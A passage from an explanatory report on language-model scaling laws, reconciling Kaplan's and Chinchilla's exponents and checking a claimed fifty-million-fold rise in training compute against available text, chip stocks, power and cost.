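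The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods. For Gopher's budget it gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. It also implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. By the balance condition above, 1% more data would have lowered Gopher's loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters, whereas for Chinchilla the two effects are about equal. A well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute. That saving would have mattered to DeepMind, but a factor of 2 is small compared with growth factors in the thousands or millions.

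### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than it would have been in a short run with a schedule to match. That would make training on less data look less effective than it is.

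The main cause was that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of N, and so also left out the computation in the final layer, which calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This hardly matters in a large model, but Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimate that embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million. That share shrinks as models grow, so a count without embeddings rises faster than the true size. This makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

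Pearce and Song tested this without new large training runs. They used Chinchilla's formula to calculate losses for models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters as Kaplan did. The exponent for model size was 0.74 with the formula's original values and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Chinchilla's law can therefore produce Kaplan's result, but only for small models.

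Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to find the causes of these discrepancies. They reproduced Kaplan's setup on two collections of web text, then made changes to it one after another.

| Change to the setup | Model-size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Model-size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
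| None (Kaplan's setup) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their large batches. The warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which is longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

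The decay schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches Chinchilla's value with no decay. Porian and colleagues give the more complete explanation, because they found the warmup problem, which Pearce and Song did not, and used about a thousand times as much compute. Both studies attribute the error in Kaplan's law to its treatment of small models. The errors all shrink as models grow, which is a good reason to prefer Chinchilla's exponents for large runs.

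The counting effect also appears in spiking language models, an unrelated type of network that passes signals as discrete pulses. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports that the best size of these models, counted without embeddings, grows as C^0.75.

### Newer work on the exponents

Chinchilla's finding that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper did not match the model designs it listed. Applying a standard formula to those designs gave different counts for all 50 models, by up to 15%. Fitting the law with the alternative counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They also deliberately distorted the counts to see which errors would matter. Multiplying every count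 by the same number changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters but keeps it constant across scales, while adding the same number to every count makes the ratio drift with compute, much as leaving out embedding parameters does.

The exponent for model size varies somewhat with the text and the model. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published values, which range from 0.45 to 0.58 in studies since Chinchilla of ordinary language models trained on web text. Both extremes come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which got 0.45 on an early version of its own data and 0.58 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on some of that small dataset more than once.

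Czech and colleagues also found a bias in the fixed-budget method, which Meta used for Llama 3. The method fits a parabola, which is symmetric, to a loss curve that is symmetric only if α and β are equal. Uneven sampling of model sizes makes the error worse. On Meta's data, the method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. That error would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, because the loss changes very little near the curve's minimum.

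The more serious challenge concerns the formula itself, which adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum allows. They propose

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which is Chinchilla's formula when *k* is 1. On two large sets of runs, the best value of *k* was between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest held-out models in Meta's own set, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. In the other set it barely improved, from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on the original Chinchilla data the two formulas did about equally well.

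The new formula keeps the form of the rule for dividing the budget but changes the fitted numbers. The best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows in one set and rises in the other, so Videau and colleagues do not claim a general direction. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) instead fits a curved surface to DeepMind's smaller runs. This surface predicts the losses of DeepMind's models above 4 billion parameters with an average error of 0.8%, compared with 1.3% for the usual power law.

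The rule of 20 also depends on what counts as a token. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best model size grows in proportion to the number of bytes of text. If a tokenizer packs more text into each token, the best number of tokens per parameter is lower.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully tuned models with only a few million parameters follow scaling laws, though extrapolating from them requires caution. This is consistent with Porian and colleagues' finding that poor tuning hurts small models most.

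### Multiplying compute by fifty million

The exponents are now enough to work out what a fifty-million-fold rise would do. Under Kaplan's law, the loss is multiplied by

(5 × 10⁷)^−0.050 = 0.41,

so it falls to about 41% of its starting value. The model grows about 420,000-fold and the data only 120-fold. Under Chinchilla's law, with equal exponents, each grows by the square root of fifty million, or about 7,000-fold. The reducible loss falls to about 7% of its starting value with the exponents as DeepMind printed them, and to about 4% with the corrected ones.

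The next table also includes a tenfold rise in compute, the rise over five years at Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, and the rise from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI's own total for GPT-1 is right.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss left, Kaplan | Reducible loss left, Chinchilla | Reducible loss left, corrected | Growth of N and of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 70% | 66% | 3.2-fold |
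| 3,125 | 67% | 29% | 24% | 56-fold |
| 11 million | 44% | 8% | 6% | 3,300-fold |
| 50 million | 41% | 7% | 4% | 7,100-fold |

Kaplan's 41% is a percentage of the whole loss, because Kaplan's law has no irreducible part, while Chinchilla's 7% is a percentage of the reducible loss only. The laws are easier to compare using the absolute losses they predict for compute-optimal models at both ends of Bhatia's range, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

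| Law | Loss at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Loss at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Chinchilla, original values | 2.81 | 1.77 |
| Chinchilla, corrected values | 2.82 | 1.86 |

These are not the losses of GPT-1 and Astra, which OpenAI trained on different text and probably with a different split of compute. Kaplan's losses also come from a different dataset and tokenizer, so small differences between the laws mean little. But the gap is large at the upper end, where Kaplan's curve falls well below the minimum loss in both versions of Chinchilla's law. Under the corrected law, the total loss falls by about a third, and perplexity drops from about 17 to 6.4.

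Cutting the loss by another 1% takes about twice the compute at Chinchilla's scale and, by the corrected law, about 25 times the compute at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, where the loss can fall almost no further. Pretraining loss is therefore a very poor way to check a compute total of that size, since even a forecast as good as Marin's would leave a wide range of possible totals.

The calculation also extrapolates very far, to an upper figure 300,000 times the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments, where the value of E matters most. Videau and colleagues' formula has a lower E and a slower decline. With their fitted values, a fifty-million-fold rise in compute leaves 16% of the reducible loss in one set of runs and 28% in the other. They point out that none of their models was large enough to show the loss leveling off, so we can't tell from their data how much of it is irreducible.

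The growth of the model and the data is uncertain too. If the model-size exponent is between 0.45 and 0.58, a fifty-million-fold rise in compute means a model 3,000 to 28,000 times as large and 1,800 to 17,000 times as much data. The calculation doesn't establish whether real runs followed the optimal split or whether that much text exists. It also assumes that all of the compute went into pretraining, which is probably untrue of Astra.

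### From loss to benchmark scores

A small difference in loss can go with a large difference in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. On MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. DeepMind also changed the optimizer and the tokenizer for Chinchilla, so the better split between model size and data may not account for all of the improvement.

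Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse on four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, only a small fraction of which relates to formal logic.

For models trained in similar ways, loss is nevertheless a good guide to average benchmark scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares small models trained repeatedly on the same text with others trained on paraphrases of it. Both groups' benchmark results fall on a single curve when plotted against loss, so knowing which way a model was trained does not improve the prediction. The largest models in the study's test of its scaling law have only 600 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

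Marin has also forecast scores for its large Delphi models on MMLU, on the programming test HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two-step method combines a scaling law for compute with patterns in the scores of existing models.

Abilities that small models lack are harder to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* described tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved quickly. On such tasks, small runs provide almost no information about the later rise, even when their losses fall smoothly. Porian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work, because most of the abilities that matter don't appear in models as small as theirs, and they consider predicting those abilities from small experiments an open problem. Forecasting is also difficult near the top of a benchmark, because scores can't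 exceed 100%. Once the best models have nearly solved a test, it no longer measures improvement, even though the loss continues to fall.

Reinforcement learning breaks the link between pretraining loss and capability more thoroughly. On the Epoch index, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The best score on the index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so the gap represents about a year and a half of progress. A pretraining scaling law would have predicted almost none of it, because the two models' pretraining losses are nearly equal.

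## Checking a growth factor against model sizes and available text

Checking a growth factor like fifty million requires a compute total, which comes from multiplying the factor by the compute of a particular starting run. Because C = 6ND, that total implies a certain model size and amount of text. If no such model or text exists, either the total is wrong or much of the compute went into something other than pretraining.

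### What fifty million times a 2021 run would need

Five years before the end of 2026, one of the largest known runs was Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Fifty million times that is 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter,

N = √(C/120) = 6.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters,

D = 20N = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

The claimed run would need 650 trillion parameters and 13 quadrillion tokens. According to Kimi (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot's model website, Kimi K3 is the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion of them as active. The claimed run would need more than 6,000 times as many active parameters, and secrecy about closed models can't explain a gap that large.

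The standard estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2022, revised 2024). The paper starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in each input gives a median of 510 trillion. The paper then adjusts for quality and repetition. Developers can use only 10 to 40% of web text without hurting the model, but they can use it more than once, which the paper treats as multiplying its value by three to five.

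In a summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) report a resulting effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This stock already includes repetition, so it should be compared with D, the number of tokens processed, without multiplying by the number of passes. The claimed run would need 43 times the central estimate and 13 times the top of the interval.

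The original version of this estimate was much too low. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024, the year Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. But another upward revision would not make the claim true, because the claimed run would need more text than even the unfiltered totals.

| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval | Claimed run's need as a multiple of the median |
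|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 | 99 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 | 25 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | 4.2 |
| Images | 300 | none given | 43 |
| Video | 1,350 | none given | 9.6 |

A developer could use less text by making the model larger. With 300 trillion tokens, a run of 5 × 10³¹ FLOP would need 28 quadrillion parameters, and most of the compute would be wasted. In a balanced run, limited model size and limited data each account for about half of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model could only halve it with the same data. By the corrected version of Chinchilla's law, that improvement is equivalent to increasing the compute of a balanced run about 50-fold. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gain is limited to about a factor of 100. They also estimate that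 the stock of text is enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the best possible result would match a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the claimed total.

### The same check on the eight-year rise

Fifty million times GPT-1's compute is a much smaller total. If GPT-6 Astra used 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the implied model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was trained on 56 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the available text.

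| Final run | Compute (FLOP) | Implied parameters | Implied tokens | Share of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 trillion | 56 trillion | 19% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan plus five years at fivefold growth | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 trillion | 102 trillion | 34% |
| Largest compute-optimal run on the stock by 2028 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 136% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan times fifty million | 5 × 10³¹ | 650 trillion | 13 quadrillion | 4,300% |

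The third row is above 100% because Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to grow to around 400 trillion tokens by 2028. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2021, training compute could rise only 50,000-fold, a thousandth of the claimed growth factor, before reaching the limit set by human text.

The number of tokens Astra would need, D, depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, but for fixed compute it grows only with the square root of that ratio. At 100 tokens per parameter, Astra would need 126 trillion tokens and 1.3 trillion parameters. If half of its compute went to reinforcement learning, the pretraining half would need 40 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The eight-year rise is therefore possible under ordinary assumptions, but this check doesn't confirm the estimate.

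### How model size and data have grown

The next table gives the number of tokens each model processed in pretraining, or the nearest published figure. The compute column is 6ND, calculated with active parameters. The newest rows come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* documents six models and their training data. The Kimi K2 figures come from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025).

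| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 116 million | all | about 100 billion | 860 | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | all | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
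| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | all | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | all | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
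| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 billion | all | 22 trillion | 680 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2026 | 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 4,700 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 375 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

From GPT-1 to Llama 3.1 405B, parameter counts grew about 3,500-fold and training tokens only about 156-fold. Nearly all the parameter growth came before 2022. Since GPT-3, the extra compute in documented models has mostly been used to train on more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 110 times as many tokens as GPT-3 and has less than a third as many active parameters.

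Epoch AI finds that language model datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues had earlier fitted a rate of 2.4-fold a year to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. If compute grew fivefold a year and was split evenly between model size and data, data would have to grow by √5, or 2.2-fold, a year. With the same split, a fifty-million-fold rise in compute over five years would require data to grow 5.9-fold a year.

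The higher of the two measured rates, 3.7-fold a year, no longer describes open-weight models. Their largest documented datasets grew from 15 trillion tokens in early 2024 to 36 trillion in 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion in 2026. Two years of growth at the higher rate would have taken them past 200 trillion. One entry in Epoch AI's list is much larger, at 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it looks doubtful because the figure for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day, is 23 trillion. Closed models may have used more than these.

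Epoch AI's dataset sizes can't be used directly as D in 6ND, because they count each distinct token once (Our World in Data, 2026), while D counts a token every time the model processes it. Epoch AI lists a dataset size of 1 billion for GPT-1, a hundredth of what the model processed, and 370 billion for GPT-3, more than the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used.

### Why developers train small models on so much text

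Chinchilla's law minimizes the cost of training and ignores the cost of running the model afterward. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. Training takes 6N operations per token and running the model takes about 2N, so if users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is

6ND + 2NT.

A smaller model reduces the compute per token in both terms, but it needs more training text to reach the same loss. When T is large, the compute saved exceeds the extra compute used for training.

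By the corrected law, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters, 35 billion, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, but serving each token would take half as much. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, according to Parekh. At that rate, serving 2.5 trillion would take about half an hour.

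Sardana and colleagues concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than they would under Chinchilla's law. They trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But a law fitted only to models with typical token-to-parameter ratios overstates how much extra text helps at such high ratios, so the calculation for a half-sized Chinchilla would be much less reliable for a model like Qwen3-8B.

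Villalobos and colleagues call a model "overtrained by 5x" if it has five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Such a model uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as an optimal model trained with the same compute. In their model of a developer's revenue and costs, overtraining by as much as 100x, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, can maximize profit. Three models in the table exceed that, though all are small or sparse. Llama 3.1 405B, which took more compute than any other model in the table, is overtrained by only about 2x.

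Overtraining by 5x would exhaust the stock of text at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only six times the estimate for Astra, instead of 5 × 10²⁸.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models depart from the optimal split in another way. The parameters that are inactive for one token still help the model, because different tokens use different experts. Moonshot's researchers found that adding experts consistently lowered the loss when the number of operations was held fixed. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's design, calls this a "sparsity scaling law". Kimi K2 has 384 experts, up from 256 in DeepSeek-V3, but still uses eight for each token.

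*K2-Horizon* reports the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The K2 Team trained the sparse 36B-A4B and the dense 32B on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model used a seventh of the active parameters, and so about a seventh of the compute, but matched the dense one or came within a few points on every benchmark. Sparsity may not explain the whole result, because the sparse model also used a new form of attention.

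The rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from dense models, so it is unclear whether to count total or active parameters when applying it to a sparse one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 670 tokens per active parameter and 21 per total parameter. The match between 21 and 20 is probably a coincidence, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 113 tokens per total parameter.

Sparsity makes the model size implied by the claimed run even less plausible. If only 3% of the parameters were active, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 650 trillion active parameters would mean a total of about 21 quadrillion. Sparsity also makes Astra's estimated compute harder to reconcile with the available text. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, using all of that compute for pretraining would take about 330 trillion tokens, slightly more than the stock of available text. OpenAI could have avoided this with more active parameters,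 synthetic text or a large share of reinforcement learning.

### Repeating text

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year. Developers can make up part of the difference by training on the same text several times.

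Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition costs by training more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. Up to about four passes, it cost almost nothing. Their largest model ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They replaced D in Chinchilla's formula with an effective amount of data,

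D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions, one less than the number of passes. The fitted constant R\* is about 15.

| Passes | Equivalent in fresh text (multiples of U) | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| no limit | 16 | 0% |

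The formula limits how much repeating text can help. If 40% of the indexed web is usable, U is about 200 trillion tokens, and training on them any number of times is equivalent to training on at most 3,300 trillion fresh tokens. The claimed run needs four times that many, so repetition could not make up the shortfall.

Newer measurements are less favorable. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters for their main experiments. A token was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one on the second pass. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after

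2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, which is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts that point at about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong argue that such formulas can't represent the worst cases, because they assume that repetition never does harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

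Earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition hurts large models more because the answer depends on whether the amount of distinct text grows with the model. The best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion when every model trained on the same text, but it barely changed when larger models had more distinct text. A developer scaling up a model on a fixed stock of text is in the first situation. Replaying one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next also did far more damage than spreading the repeats out.

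Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that when text was scarce, the best weight decay, a setting that discourages memorization by keeping parameters small, was 30 times the usual value. By also averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, they matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data. They tested this on 200 million tokens and predict that the gain persists at larger scales. Even if it applied to the full 300 trillion tokens, they would be equivalent to about 1,550 trillion, an eighth of what the claimed run needs.

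### Other media and synthetic text

Code is the easiest substitute for ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks that involved only natural language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens each. Using them would violate users' privacy, though, and no single developer has access to them all.

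Token counts for video are hard to compare with those for text. Parekh reports that Nvidia trained its Cosmos models, which simulate physical scenes, on 20 million hours of video, or 9 quadrillion tokens. By that count, the video would supply most of the tokens the claimed run would need. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, which would make 20 million hours only about 2 trillion tokens. The first count is about 4,000 times the second because each of its tokens covers a much smaller piece of video.

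Synthetic text, which models write to train other models, has no fixed supply. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues called it one of the most promising ways around the shortage, but said it had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. One known danger is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose the variety of human writing. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering mass-produced machine text out of web data for this reason. According to a study Parekh cites, AI wrote more than half of new English web articles by late 2024, though the share then leveled off.

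Developers now deliberately use synthetic text beyond small experiments. The K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, including worked mathematics, programming tasks, dialogues and rewritten documents. In its tests, the team still got better results from a mix with a large share of web text.

Synthetic text could in principle supply the 13 quadrillion tokens that the claimed run needs. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters could write them with about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is nearly three times Astra's estimated training compute but a negligible part of the run's 5 × 10³¹. No one knows whether a model would learn much from them, because the K2 Team's 10 trillion tokens are less than a thousandth of that amount.

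## Checking a growth factor against chips, power and money

A company that got around the shortage of human text would still need chips, electricity and money. In the chip-time formula, the growth factor for training compute is the product of the growth factors for chip count, speed per chip, run length and utilization.

### The parts of compute growth

Epoch AI measured how fast each part has grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The intervals cover the middle 80% of its bootstrap samples, except for utilization, which has a 90% interval.

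| Part | Growth per year | Interval | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 14-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 8.4-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 5.6-fold |
| Utilization | 1.1 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.6-fold |

The first three rows multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, and including utilization raises that to 4.0. Epoch AI's direct fit to training compute in the same sample gives 4.17. The product of the three separate trends is lower because each trend covers a different set of models, depending on what developers disclosed. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. Some of this agreement is automatic, since Epoch AI calculates part of its compute totals from chip time.

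The table has no row for the number format, which affects the speed per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit speed, but 3.0-fold a year when each system is measured in its fastest format. Shorter formats therefore added about 11% a year.

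According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, that source of growth is nearly exhausted because the usual number formats already use only 8 or 4 bits.

Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of the leading systems across all owners grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each contributed a factor of 1.6. Training compute grew faster mainly because runs got longer. Multiplying the 3.0-fold growth of company systems by the 1.4-fold growth in run length gives 4.2-fold growth in training compute a year.

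Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*. A run of length T has to start T years before the deadline, with the chips and methods of that time, so its value is proportional to

T × e^(−*r*T).

This is largest when T = 1/*r*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, *r* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects the largest language model runs to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. Once runs stop lengthening, a fivefold yearly trend drops to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster.

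### How many chips exist

To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes months, only about 12 to 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* more recently reported that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the total sold kept growing at that rate, it reached about 50 million by the end of 2026.

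Epoch AI has published two other growth rates for chips: an earlier estimate that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and a current one of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI describes the first as growth in total capacity, but both are fits to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The first is higher because it includes 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly sales grew about sixfold.

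No laboratory can use more than a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
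| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold in two years. About half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users, and the rest had to cover both experiments and training runs. The largest single data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

### What a run of 5 × 10³¹ FLOP would need

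On H100 chips with 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and 100 days, the claimed run would take

5 × 10³¹ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400) = 1.46 × 10¹⁰ chips.

That is 14.6 billion H100s, about 290 times the world's estimated stock. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number, but all the AI chips in the world would still need 40 years to finish the run if they did nothing else.

Future production wouldn't supply enough chips either. Pilz and colleagues calculate that factories could make between 7.4 and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030. At the higher rate, making 14.6 billion chips would take about a century.

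The next table adds power and cost, using the chip prices and power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data. The second column shows the improvement that newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic would bring.

| | H100, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 14.6 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Power for the data centers | 20 terawatts | 6.9 terawatts |
| Price of the chips alone | $370 trillion | $110 trillion |

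The power figures are twice the chips' rated power, because servers, networking and cooling need electricity too. Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is close to the 1.4 kilowatts this rule gives for an H100.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China. The two countries together therefore generate about 1.8 terawatts. The claimed run would need 11 times that much power on H100s and almost four times as much on B200s.

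The full cost would be higher than the price of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for a capacity of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 each. At that rate, the H100 version of the claimed run would cost about $730 trillion, roughly seven years of world economic output. Renting the chips for 100 days at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost less, about $88 trillion, if enough were available.

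The eight-year rise passes the same test easily. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done all the arithmetic for Astra in about 16 days at 40% utilization, even with 16-bit numbers.

### The largest multiple that five years could support

Of the model pairs compared earlier, GPT-1 to GPT-4 had the fastest rise in training compute over about five years. The reported hardware for the two runs shows where the growth came from.

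| Part | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-4 (2023) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 8 | 25,000 | 3,125 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 12 trillion | 312 trillion | 26 |
| Length of the run | 30 days | 95 days | 3.2 |
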